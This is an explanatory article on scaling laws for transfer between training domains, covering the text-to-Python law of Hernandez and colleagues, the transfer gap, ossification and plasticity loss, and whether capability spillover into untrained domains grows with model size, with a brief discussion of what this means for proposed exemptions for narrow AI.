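# Scaling laws for transfer, and whether spillover between domains grows with model size

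## What transfer between domains is and how it is measured

Transfer, in machine learning, is the change in a model's performance on one kind of data that comes from training it on another kind. A model that has trained on a lot of English text, for example, needs far fewer examples of computer code to become good at code. Scaling laws for transfer are formulas that predict the size of this effect from quantities a developer knows in advance, mainly the size of the model and the amount of training data. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) presents the best-known one, based on measurements of how much models pretrained on English text gain when they are then trained on Python code. That work led researchers to ask whether transfer rises predictably with model size, and whether they can forecast what a model trained on one subject will be able to do in others.

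### Training, loss and scaling laws

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The model's size, written $N$, is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that its predictions depend on. Training adjusts the parameters to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next in the training text. The loss measures the model's error on held-out data, which is text not used in training. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each held-out token, so a lower loss is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave each a probability of one tenth would have a loss of 2.30.

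Developers usually pretrain a model in a large first run, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of target data. The usual point of comparison is a model "trained from scratch", which skips pretraining and learns the target data from a random start. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, roughly $6ND$ for a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, data or compute. The standard one for language comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), often called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced:

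$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite data. The fit used more than 400 models, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), and gave exponents of $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. *Predict before you train* (2026) quotes these values for comparison with its own law for particle-physics data.

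Suppose the floor is 1.70, the size penalty 0.40 and the data penalty 0.30, for a loss of 2.40. Ten times the parameters multiplies the size penalty by $10^{-0.34}$, or about 0.46, which reduces it to 0.18 and the loss to 2.18. Another factor of ten reduces the penalty to 0.08 and the loss to 2.08. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.22 and the second by only 0.10, because under a power law, each multiplication of the input by the same factor removes the same fraction of the remaining penalty.

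Such a formula summarises past runs and can fail outside their range, and the same is true of laws for transfer. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula and found that it extrapolated poorly from small runs to large ones, with predictions getting worse as the difference in compute grew.

### Transfer, spillover and specialists

The source domain is the kind of data a model trains on, and the target domain is the different kind it is tested on. Transfer is negative when training on the source makes the model worse at the target. Training on English may help with Python more than training on Python helps with English, so Hernandez and colleagues treat the closeness of two domains as dependent on the direction of transfer. Spillover is transfer to a domain that the developers did not train for. A specialist is a model trained wholly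 or mainly on one domain, such as protein sequences or chess games.

Whether spillover grows with model size matters most to people who want narrow systems instead of general ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would stop the development of more capable general models but still allow "safe and beneficial narrow AI models". Anthony Aguirre's *Engineering the future*, the chapter of Keep The Future Human on "Tool AI", ranks systems that are "capable but narrow and very controllable (like AlphaGo)" among the least problematic. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that narrow agents trained on a limited dataset might be safe to run if the limits on their capabilities keep the risk of losing control small enough. *AI Must Embrace Specialization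 via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, by Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), also favors superhuman specialists, but on the grounds that they will perform better. The safety argument depends on specialists staying narrow as they become superhuman. The draft treaty would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, but at the common ratio of twenty tokens per parameter, that limit still allows a model of about 90 billion parameters. If a specialist of that size picked up skills well outside its subject, an exemption for narrow systems could cover a model that was no longer narrow.

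### Four yardsticks

The simplest way to measure transfer is to compare the loss or test score on the target domain before and after training on the source. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, point out that overall loss can follow a smooth power law as models grow, while accuracy on individual tasks may climb, level off or fall. A smooth trend in one measure therefore doesn't establish a smooth trend in the other.

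Effective data transferred converts the benefit into an amount of data. It is the extra target data that a same-sized model trained from scratch would have needed to match the pretrained one. To measure it, Hernandez and colleagues trained models from scratch on Python datasets of many sizes and plotted loss against the amount of data. They then took a model pretrained on text, fine-tuned it on a small Python dataset, and looked up how much Python the from-scratch curve required for the same loss. In their illustration a model with 40 million parameters, fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, had the benefit of roughly a thousand times as much again, or some 300 million characters. (The law they fitted to such measurements is a power law in model size and fine-tuning data.)

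What would be left for target data to do if source data were unlimited? Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, answers with a formula for the loss after $p$ steps of pretraining and $f$ data points of fine-tuning:

$$L(p, f) = (A \cdot p^{-\alpha} + G) \cdot f^{-\beta} + E$$

As $p$ grows without limit, the first term in the bracket vanishes and the loss approaches $G \cdot f^{-\beta} + E$. No training can remove $E$. The constant $G$, called the transfer gap, sets how much reducible loss remains after unlimited pretraining on the source, which only more target data can lower. With $G = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the loss above $E$ is 0.50 with a thousand fine-tuning points and 0.40 with ten thousand. Stronger transfer means a smaller gap but more effective data transferred.

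The fourth measure, compute slowdown, is how many times more compute a model trained without a domain needs to match one trained with it, so it also falls as transfer gets stronger. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained one series of models on web text with the medical material filtered out and another on the unfiltered text. For each filtered model, they used the unfiltered series' curve to find the compute needed to reach the same loss on medical articles, and compared that with the compute the filtered model had used. A slowdown of 1 would mean that the rest of the web text had fully made up for the missing medical material. For their largest models, the slowdown was more than 7,000.

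These measures can give conflicting results for the same models. In an invented example, one developer trains models only on computer code, another trains models of the same sizes on medical text, and both test on medical text. The large models have ten times the parameters of the small ones and are trained on ten times as many tokens, so they use a hundred times the compute. The floor is 2.00, and the distance to it scales as compute to the power −0.10 for the medical models and −0.05 for the code models.

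| | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Code specialist, loss on medical text | 3.50 | 3.19 |
| Medically trained model, loss on medical text | 3.00 | 2.63 |
| Specialist's shortfall | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Compute slowdown | about 58 | about 580 |

Untrained models of both sizes perform equally badly because they guess blindly, so the specialist's improvement from 3.50 to 3.19 is growth in transfer. This is the relevant measure for a safety evaluator worried about what the specialist can do on its own. But the specialist has also fallen further behind a model trained directly on medicine, so someone deciding whether to collect medical data would reasonably conclude that transfer has weakened.

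The shortfall in loss grew by 12 percent while the slowdown grew tenfold, and whether the slowdown row exaggerates the change or reveals it depends on one's purpose. The exponents explain the difference. If the specialist's distance to the floor falls as $C^{-a}$ and the directly trained model's as $C^{-b}$, then the slowdown grows as $C^{1 - a/b}$, which here is $C^{0.5}$. The slowdown rises whenever $a$ is smaller than $b$, even though the specialist improves at every step. Rathi and Radford found this pattern in their filtered models, which kept improving on medical text as they grew, but with a smaller exponent than the unfiltered ones. The filtered models were far from specialists, since they were trained on text about everything except medicine. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) track how the differences between test domains change with scale, and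 conclude that scale does not even out all of them.

### Size, amount and breadth

"Scale" also has several meanings. A developer can enlarge the model, train it on more of the same source data, or widen the range of subjects in that data, and each change might affect transfer differently. Hernandez and colleagues varied model size and kept the pretraining text the same. Barnett instead fine-tuned fifteen snapshots of one 2.8-billion-parameter model, taken at different points in its pretraining, so his results show how transfer changes with the amount of source data but not with model size. He had tried to include size but dropped it because his budget did not cover enough runs for a reliable fit.

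Many other studies change model size and the amount of training text together to get the lowest loss from a given compute budget. With compute fixed at $C = 6ND$, the Chinchilla formula puts this minimum where $\alpha A N^{-\alpha} = \beta B D^{-\beta}$. If the two exponents are equal, this reduces to $D/N = (B/A)^{1/\alpha}$, which does not depend on the budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) attributes the nearly constant ratio of tokens to parameters to the fitted exponents being close. The ratio is about twenty, and researchers who follow it, as Rathi and Radford did for models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, give a model thirty times larger about thirty times more text. One therefore cannot tell from their curves whether model size or the amount of text caused a change in transfer.

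Breadth is harder to measure, and it interacts with the other two. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), models trained with little compute did best with a strict filter that kept only the 3 percent of web documents that best matched a set of target tests. Looser filters overtook it as compute grew. This shift was much more gradual when the number of tokens increased but model size stayed fixed, which suggests that larger models in particular make better use of varied data.

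Some narrow skills may even require broad training. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, trained small networks on an artificial puzzle that combined four simpler puzzles. When the training data included the simpler puzzles, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined one, but none of the 40 trained on the combined puzzle alone learned it within two billion examples. They call the task "fairly contrived" and note that self-driving cars do well without training on a broad range of text. Still, if real skills build on each other in this way, some strong specialist models will need broad training, which would make them harder to distinguish from generalists.

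### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on transfer comes from several study designs, and most disputes about it are about what a given design can show. The design that requires the fewest resources uses models that other people have already trained. For example, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) fitted a single law to about 100 public models. The other designs require control over the training data or access to a model's internals, except for forecasting tests, which can build on any of the designs. A recurring problem is hidden overlap, where target-domain data goes unnoticed in the source data and makes ordinary learning look like transfer.

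| Design | What it can show | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a pretrained model on target data | How much target data the pretraining replaces | The model has studied the target by the time of the test, so this is not spillover |
| Joint training on a mixture of domains | How much a unit of source data counts for on the target | Again the model sees the target during training |
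| Removing one domain from the data | What all the remaining data supply on the missing subject | The remaining data are broad, and an imperfect filter leaves hidden overlap |
| Training on one source alone | Spillover from a true specialist | A specialist may fail a test because its format is unfamiliar |
| Inspecting model internals | A mechanism that two domains share | A shared mechanism need not improve performance |
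| Comparing released models | Patterns over a wide range of sizes | Data and training methods differ along with size |
| Forecasting larger models from smaller ones, then checking | Whether a regularity holds beyond the runs behind it | Success in one pair of domains may not carry over to another |

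## The text-to-Python experiment and its scaling law

Hernandez and three colleagues at OpenAI set out to express transfer in units of data. A 0.1 fall in loss is hard to interpret, but a developer who learns that pretraining was as useful as 300 million characters of Python can compare that with the cost of collecting them.

### Three ways to train a Python model

They trained transformers, the neural-network design behind most current language models, to predict Python code. The models reached Python by three routes:

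- training from scratch on Python
- pretraining on English text, then fine-tuning on Python
- pretraining on an equal mix of English text and code in other programming languages, then fine-tuning on Python

The English data was 24 billion characters from web pages, Wikipedia and books. The Python data was 22 billion characters from public GitHub repositories, with 3 percent held out for testing. The mixed route used another 240 billion characters of code, mostly C, Java, JavaScript and C++. Model size and the amount of Python each spanned four orders of magnitude. Each run continued until the loss on held-out Python stopped falling.

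When the amount of Python training data is fixed, models trained from scratch soon reach a size beyond which adding parameters doesn't improve performance, because the data is the limit. Models pretrained on text keep improving past that size, though more slowly than they would with plenty of Python data.

Comparing the loss curves of from-scratch and fine-tuned models gives the effective data transferred, $D_T$. If a model fine-tuned on $D_F$ characters of Python reaches the same loss as a from-scratch model trained on $D_E$ characters, then $D_T = D_E - D_F$.

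The method becomes unreliable when Python is plentiful, because the from-scratch curve is then almost flat and a tiny error in the loss greatly changes the matching amount of data. Hernandez and colleagues therefore concentrated on what they call the low-data regime. They define $D(N)$ as the amount of Python that brings a model of size $N$ within 1 percent of the loss it would reach with unlimited Python, and count a run as low-data if it uses less than a tenth of that. To estimate $D(N)$, they used a 99 percent threshold for the from-scratch models but 95 percent for the fine-tuned ones, partly because the fit looked better that way.

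### The fitted law

In the low-data regime, one equation described the results well across four orders of magnitude in model size and three in fine-tuning data:

$$D_T = k \cdot (D_F)^{\alpha} \cdot N^{\beta}$$

Here $N$ leaves out the parameters that encode the vocabulary and word positions, and the data are in characters.

| Pretraining data | $k$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
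| Half text, half non-Python code | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

For a text-pretrained model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, $(3 \times 10^5)^{0.18}$ is about 9.7 and $(4 \times 10^7)^{0.38}$ is about 774. Multiplying their product by 19,000 gives 142 million characters, about 475 times the fine-tuning data. The loss curves in the paper's illustration give a ratio of roughly 1,000 for the same model, so the law's estimate is too low by about a factor of two. That error is modest for a formula that covers such a wide range, but it would matter to a developer budgeting for a data purchase.

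The same arithmetic for other cases gives these amounts of effective data transferred, in millions of characters:

| Python used in fine-tuning | Text, 40M parameters | Text, 400M parameters | Half code, 40M parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 characters | 142 | 342 | 546 |
| 3 million | 215 | 517 | 680 |
| 30 million | 326 | 782 | 849 |

Ten times the parameters multiplies transfer by $10^{0.38}$, or 2.4, whatever the amount of Python, while ten times the Python multiplies it by only 1.5 after text pretraining. Transfer therefore falls quickly as a multiple of the fine-tuning data, from 475 to 72 to 11 down the first column. Since $\beta$ is about twice $\alpha$, a tenfold larger model increases transfer about as much as a hundredfold more Python. Hernandez and colleagues suggest using this trade-off to decide whether expensive data are worth collecting. A developer could fine-tune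 on 1 percent and 10 percent of the existing data, try a few model sizes, and see which change helps more.

The equation's form came from inspecting the data, not from theory. Plots of $D_T$ itself gave noisy lines. The paper then plotted the fraction of effective data that came from transfer, $D_T / (D_F + D_T)$, on a logit scale, which stretches out differences near 0 and 1. For each amount of fine-tuning data, the points fell close to a straight line, and the lines all had about the same slope, 0.38. A further fit captured how the lines shifted with $D_F$. The paper doesn't describe testing the law on larger models excluded from the fit, so the quality of the fit is little evidence of how well the law forecasts.

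Hernandez and colleagues interpret the exponent $\alpha$ as a measure of how close the source is to the target, with a smaller value meaning closer. One way to see why is that when $\alpha$ is near zero, the benefit of pretraining barely depends on how much Python the model is then trained on, as if it could already use what it had learned. A larger $\alpha$ means that the model needs target examples to use that earlier learning. Adding other programming languages to the pretraining data roughly halved $\alpha$, which fits this interpretation.

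The exponent on model size, $\beta$, was 0.38 for both kinds of pretraining. The authors concluded that $\beta$ appears to depend only on the model's architecture and the target, and hypothesized that it measures how well the architecture generalizes on that target. If so, the choice of source data would change how much transfers but not how fast transfer grows with model size, and a developer could measure that growth rate once per target and reuse it for any specialist. However, the evidence comes from one target and two sources, and one source makes up half of the other.

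### Extrapolating to the size of GPT-3

The law also gave Hernandez and colleagues a rough estimate for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model of 2020. They wanted to know how much Python a text-pretrained model of that size would effectively have at the start, before any fine-tuning. The formula gives zero when $D_F$ is zero, so they used a single character instead. The answer was 370 million characters. With half the pretraining on other programming languages, it was 4.1 billion. (They also added a known amount of Python to the pretraining text, to check that stray Python did not account for most of the effect.)

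They then put 300 characters of examples into the formula, as a stand-in for a few-shot prompt. This multiplies the estimate by 2.8 for text pretraining and 1.7 for the mixture. Given this, they were not surprised that GPT-3 scored 10 to 15 points higher with a few examples than with none on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. They had expected few-shot transfer to rise more than tenfold when half the pretraining data was code, but by these figures the gain is just under sevenfold. They concluded that training on other programming languages is a poor substitute for training on Python.

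The authors call these estimates speculative. The estimates require extrapolating to a model two orders of magnitude larger than any in the experiment and a dataset five orders of magnitude smaller than the smallest Python dataset, and treating examples in a prompt as if the model had trained on them. The law also describes models pretrained on 24 billion characters of text, while GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so the estimates are for a hypothetical model of GPT-3's size pretrained on much less text.

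### A growing amount but a shrinking share

Larger models gain more from English pretraining when they are fine-tuned on Python, but they can also use more Python data. The question of spillover therefore depends more on whether $D_T$ grows as fast as the amount of Python a model can use than on the growth in $D_T$ alone. The comparison below combines exponents from separate experiments, and none of the papers cited here makes it.

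If the data that a model of size $N$ can use grow as $N^{\gamma}$, the share that transfer supplies changes as $N^{0.38 - \gamma}$, so it falls whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.38. One estimate of $\gamma$ comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, in which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that the text a model needs to avoid overfitting (fitting the quirks of its training data at the expense of new text) grows as $N^{0.74}$. A model eight times larger therefore needs about five times the data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* found that the best use of a fixed compute budget requires data to grow in proportion to model size, which makes $\gamma$ equal to 1. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), other researchers have replicated this rough proportionality, though the best ratio depends on the quality of the data.

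Both estimates come from natural language, mostly English, but the target here is code. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 models purely on code, with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters, and fitted the Chinchilla formula to the results. Their exponents were 0.4853 for model size and 0.2983 for data, so the compute-optimal amount of data grows with model size $N$ as $N^{0.4853/0.2983}$, or about $N^{1.63}$. They attribute this need for data to the repetitiveness of code, since a model must read a lot of it to encounter anything new. In a test with more compute, a model trained on 150 tokens per parameter did better than models trained on the usual 20 or on 424.

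| Source of the estimate | Growth of usable data | Transfer's share after 10× the parameters | After 100× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, English text | $N^{0.74}$ | 44% of its starting value | 19% |
| *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* | $N^{1}$ | 24% | 5.8% |
| Luo and colleagues, code | $N^{1.63}$ | 5.7% | 0.3% |

Each tenfold increase in model size divides the share by about 2.3 or 4.2 with the natural-language exponents, and by about 18 with the exponents for code. The share is already small at GPT-3's size, where the overfitting rule of Kaplan and colleagues requires about a trillion tokens. The 370 million characters of transferred Python would be less than 0.04 percent of that, even if every character counted as a whole token.

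The calculation holds the pretraining text fixed, as the experiment did. If larger models were pretrained on more text, transfer might grow faster than $N^{0.38}$, but we can't tell from the experiment by how much. The calculation also holds the fine-tuning data fixed and applies only in the low-data regime. "Usable data" means different things in different rows of the table, because avoiding overfitting and using compute efficiently are different goals. The natural comparison would be with $D(N)$, which Hernandez and colleagues estimated for Python, but they describe their fit for it as noisy.

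The share would even stay level under a rule published by Kaplan and colleagues, though later work has replaced that rule. They concluded that most of a compute budget should go to larger models, with data growing only as about $N^{0.37}$, which almost exactly matches the growth of transfer. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* found that their training set-up had biased this result. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule (the plan for shrinking the size of each training update) for every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be and so understated the value of data relative to model size.

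The same conclusion follows from the loss, by way of a combined formula that Hernandez and colleagues propose. They take the equation of Kaplan and colleagues for from-scratch training and put the effective data transferred in place of the dataset size:

$$L \approx (s + d)^{0.103}, \qquad s = (N_C/N)^{0.74}, \qquad d = D_C/D_T$$

The term $s$ reflects the model's limited size and $d$ its limited data. $N_C$ and $D_C$ are constants, and the exponents 0.103 and 0.74 come from the fit to English. As $N$ grows, $s$ shrinks as $N^{-0.74}$ but $d$ only as $N^{-0.38}$, because $D_T$ grows as $N^{0.38}$. Eventually the shortage of target data accounts for nearly all the loss, which then falls as $N^{-0.039}$ (the exponent is $0.38 \times 0.103$). Ten times the parameters then cuts the loss by 9 percent. The same increase would cut it by 16 percent for a model with unlimited Python data, and would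 not help a from-scratch model limited to the small Python dataset. Pretraining thus preserves about half of the normal return to size. However, these percentages depend on the English exponents, and the underlying equation fit the paper's own from-scratch Python runs poorly.

More direct support comes from *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), which compares two ways of using a small set of target data about music. Some models were trained on it only in fine-tuning, while for others it also made up 2 percent of the pretraining data. The second group ended with a lower loss, and its advantage widened with model size, up to the largest models, at 3 billion parameters. General pretraining was therefore a weaker substitute for early exposure to the target data in larger models. The paper attributes this to larger models memorizing a small fine-tuning set more readily. That is a different mechanism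 from a growing need for data, although the two could operate together.

Luo and colleagues found a related pattern when they added natural-language text to code during training. The extra text helped small models when little code was available, but at 0.94 billion parameters, training on code alone gave a lower loss at every amount of code they considered. This comparison comes from curves fitted to the runs. The models also learned text and code together, so the experiment is similar to the fine-tuning experiment but does not replicate it.

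### When pretraining gets in the way

Pretraining could hurt performance when Python was plentiful. Models with a million parameters and more than 100 million characters of Python did better when trained from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues call this effect ossification. Their idea is that pretraining hardens the parameters, so they adapt less well to new data. Their smallest pretrained models never caught up with those trained from scratch, even with ten or a hundred times the Python a model that size would normally need.

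The transfer law cannot describe an ossified model, which has negative effective data transferred, because every quantity on the law's right-hand side is positive and so $D_T$ is always positive. The graphs of the fit leave out the negative points. The paper compares pretraining in these cases to an especially bad starting position for the parameters. It suggests that better tuning might overcome the problem and that large models might behave differently, but tests neither idea.

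Later research on "loss of plasticity", a decline in a network's ability to learn new material after long training, bears on both. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned snapshots of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, to follow instructions. The snapshot taken after 3 trillion tokens of pretraining scored up to 3 percent worse on a test of instruction-following than the one taken after 2.3 trillion, although it was the better model before fine-tuning. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. In smaller controlled runs, longer pretraining made models more sensitive to any change in their parameters, so the same amount of fine-tuning erased more of what they had already learned. Part of the problem is therefore forgetting, which is distinct from ossification.

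Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, measured the effect of size more directly. They trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. At intervals they copied the model, trained the copy on a ninth language, Vietnamese, and recorded how quickly its loss fell. At first, training on the other languages helped most of the models learn Vietnamese, and it helped larger ones more. The improvement over the first round reached 0.5 percent for the model with 53 million parameters and more than 1.5 percent for the one with 314 million. After that, further training made Vietnamese harder to learn.

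The reversal came later in larger models, but less than proportionally. Its onset grew as $N^{0.83}$, so a model ten times larger can train on about 6.7 times as many tokens before its ability to learn starts to decline. Extrapolating this law gives an onset of 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 9 trillion for one with 7 billion, which Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out agrees with what Springer and colleagues saw at those sizes. The same formula gives about 10 trillion tokens for 8 billion parameters, and Llama-3-8B, a widely used open model, was trained on 15 trillion. But a model of that size is 25 times larger than the largest in the fit, and two of the eight fitted models lie well off the line. Training on a steady mixture of the eight languages also produced the decline in the three small models tested, so abrupt switches between languages are not the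 only cause.

More pretraining may stop helping well before these points. *EvoLM* (2025), using models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, found that the benefit for later training on a specific domain levelled off at about 80 to 160 tokens per parameter, and that performance on some tasks then fell. For a billion-parameter model, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues predict an onset equivalent to 1,800 tokens per parameter.

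There is also some evidence for the hope that tuning would help. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step and is usually 0.1. On a set of reasoning tasks, models pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter did best after fine-tuning when weight decay was 1.0, and a model pretrained on 140 tokens per parameter did best at 0.3. Stronger weight decay helped in models of up to 4 billion parameters. In some cases the models that adapted best had a worse loss at the end of pretraining, so choosing settings by pretraining loss alone can produce a model that transfers less.

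None of these plasticity studies repeats the comparison behind ossification, which is between a pretrained model and one trained from scratch when target data is abundant. A model can learn more slowly than it once did and still perform much better than one trained from scratch. For forecasting transfer, though, the studies add a variable that the 2021 law lacks, which is how the model was pretrained. Two models of the same size, fine-tuned on the same data, can benefit differently depending on the length and settings of their pretraining.

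### Limits of the experiment

Hernandez and colleagues list eight limitations, some of which concern training. They took their training settings from earlier work on English and, apart from a few trials with other learning rates, did not tune them for code or for fine-tuning. On the smallest datasets, training ended before the learning rate had finished its initial rise. They found no good formula for the from-scratch losses, so the law describes transfer relative to other models instead of giving the loss directly. The law also has no true zero-shot case, and they did not explore ways to measure its coefficients with less compute.

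All the models were transformers trained to predict the next token, which limits how far the result generalizes. The experiment did not show whether the law would hold for supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, or for reinforcement learning, where it learns by trial and error from rewards. Many of the best-known specialist systems, including the Go program AlphaZero, learned by reinforcement learning.

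The experiment tested transfer only to Python. "Scaling Laws for Transfer" argues that English and Python are different enough to represent other distant pairs of domains, but acknowledges that Python files contain English in their comments and function names. The training data of a model specialized in protein sequences would have no such overlap with English.

They doubted that a power law would fit every pair of domains, and the exponents can be very different where later researchers have fitted one. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) applies the same equation to transformers that read electrical recordings of the heart. On three sets of diagnostic tasks, the exponent on fine-tuning data, $\alpha$, was between 1.78 and 2.59, compared with 0.18 for text to Python. At 1.78, ten times the fine-tuning data multiplies the effective data transferred by 60, so the transfer per fine-tuning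 example grows as the dataset grows, whereas for Python it shrinks. The tasks with these high values share similar diagnostic standards, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a small $\alpha$ indicates a close match between source and target.

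## Later fine-tuning experiments and the transfer gap

The text-to-Python law describes a single target, so its growth rate of $N^{0.38}$ could be specific to code. Christina Kim, then in OpenAI's Scholars program, repeated the experiment in 2021 with human languages as targets. She pretrained six transformers, with 3.3 million to 124 million parameters, on 26 billion tokens of English web text. She then fine-tuned them on Chinese, Spanish and German datasets whose sizes spanned six orders of magnitude, and trained models from scratch on the same data for comparison.

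In all three languages, pretraining supplied a larger share of the effective data as the model grew and a smaller share as the fine-tuning set grew, as Hernandez and colleagues had found with Python. Pretraining helped most with German, then Spanish, then Chinese. For a model with 16 million parameters, the advantage over training from scratch disappeared at about 10 million tokens of Chinese but lasted until about 100 million tokens of Spanish.

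Kim attributes this order to how closely each language resembles English, but two features of her set-up could explain part of it. Her tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) was designed for English and needs many more tokens to represent Chinese. Her Chinese text also came from a question-and-answer collection, while the Spanish and German came from a general web crawl.

Zheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Language Barriers*, extended the English-to-Chinese comparison to 40 model sizes, from 40 million to 5 billion parameters. Models that started from English learned faster than models that started from scratch, which saved significant compute. The Chinchilla formula has separate terms for model size and data, but the paper's law includes a term that combines them, so the value of extra data depends on model size. The benefit of starting from English also varied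 with the language and the length of training.

### Synthetic images and the origin of the transfer gap

Kim kept the amount of source data fixed, but Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues (2021) varied it in *A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer*, using computer-generated images as the source and photographs as the target. A rendering program can produce as many labelled images as a developer wants, so the practical question is when to stop.

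They looked for a formula for the test error after pretraining on $n$ synthetic images and fine-tuning on $s$ real ones. In their first trials, the error kept falling as a power of $s$ however many synthetic images they had used, while the benefit of more synthetic images eventually ran out. A simple formula with both properties is

$$L(n, s) = \delta(\gamma + n^{-\alpha})\,s^{-\beta}$$

With $s$ fixed, this becomes $Dn^{-\alpha} + C$, where $C$ is the transfer gap. The formula multiplies the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning instead of adding them because fine-tuning adjusts the whole network. Enough real images can therefore correct any weakness that pretraining leaves. If developers froze part of the network after pretraining, the errors from that part would remain no matter how much real data they added.

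Most experiments used ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with 50 layers, and up to 64,000 synthetic images. For fine-tuning, Mikami and colleagues used 1 percent of standard photograph collections, or about 12,000 images for the largest. The formula fitted well for most combinations of four source tasks and three target tasks.

They also varied the network from 18 to 152 layers for two of these combinations, and the estimated gap fell roughly as a power law in model size. They conclude that bigger models reduce the transfer gap. Their mathematical analysis covers only simple two-layer networks, but it is consistent with this, since widening those networks can make the gap arbitrarily small.

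The measured effect may not be specific to transfer, however. Mikami and colleagues assume that no error is irreducible, so $C$ includes all the error that more synthetic images would not remove. A larger network that was better at recognizing photographs would also have a lower $C$. Separating the two explanations would require training networks of each size from scratch, but the size experiment compares only pretrained networks. The estimates also depend on using the same value of $D$ in every setting, which Mikami and colleagues did because the data could not reliably determine both $D$ and $\alpha$.

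### Barnett's five targets

Barnett applied this formula to language models and added the floor $E$:

$$L(p, f) = (A \cdot p^{-\alpha} + G) \cdot f^{-\beta} + E$$

More pretraining steps, $p$, shrink only the first term in the bracket, so only more fine-tuning tokens, $f$, can offset the transfer gap, $G$.

The fifteen snapshots of the 2.8-billion-parameter model were taken at points between 0.5 billion and 299 billion tokens into pretraining on the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text. Barnett fine-tuned each snapshot on ten amounts of data from each of five targets, for a total of 750 runs. One target was a fictional encyclopedia that he generated so that the model could not have seen it before.

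| Target | Transfer gap $G$ | 95% interval | Fine-tuning exponent $\beta$ | Floor $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional encyclopedia | 2.57 | 2.34 to 3.05 | 0.123 | 0.54 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 0.95 to 1.98 | 0.126 | 1.37 |
| Enron company emails | 0.60 | 0.44 to 0.86 | 0.159 | 1.37 |
| Cat genome | 0.55 | 0.52 to 0.60 | 0.228 | 2.68 |
| Mathematics papers | 0.17 | 0.00 to 0.17 | 0.059 | 1.76 |

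The pretraining exponent $\alpha$ varied much less, from 0.61 to 0.76, so the pretraining term shrank at a similar rate for every target. For the encyclopedia, that term fell from about 5.0 at the first snapshot to 0.05 at the last, where the transfer gap accounted for nearly all the remaining reducible loss.

A developer could use these values to decide whether to spend money on more pretraining or more target data. For the last snapshot, after fine-tuning on 1,100 tokens of the encyclopedia, the fitted law predicts that unlimited further pretraining would reduce the loss by only 0.02, while ten times as much target text would reduce it by 0.27. For the mathematics papers, unlimited pretraining would reduce it by 0.027 and ten times the target text by 0.017. Collecting more target data is clearly better for the encyclopedia, but neither option would help much with the mathematics papers.

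A model trained on English seems to have a smaller gap to cat DNA than to a statistics textbook, although Barnett had expected the gap to DNA to be large. He attributes this to the high floor of 2.68, which indicates that the genome data contain little structure for a model to learn. The gap measures only the reducible loss that pretraining leaves behind, so it must be small when there is little reducible loss to begin with. A string of random digits would have a tiny gap for the same reason. A model would need to learn only that every digit is equally likely, and doing so would not show that English had taught it anything about numbers.

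With unlimited pretraining and a single token of target data, the predicted loss is $G + E$, which is 3.23 for the genome and 3.11 for the encyclopedia. These losses are similar, but according to the fit, 83 percent of the encyclopedia's loss is reducible, compared with only 17 percent of the genome's.

That division is uncertain because the fine-tuning sets held only 10 to 1,100 tokens, at most a page or two of text, and $E$ is extrapolated far beyond them. A model trained on whole genomes might learn patterns that can't be learned from samples this small, in which case the floor would be lower and the gap larger. The genome results were also the most erratic of the five.

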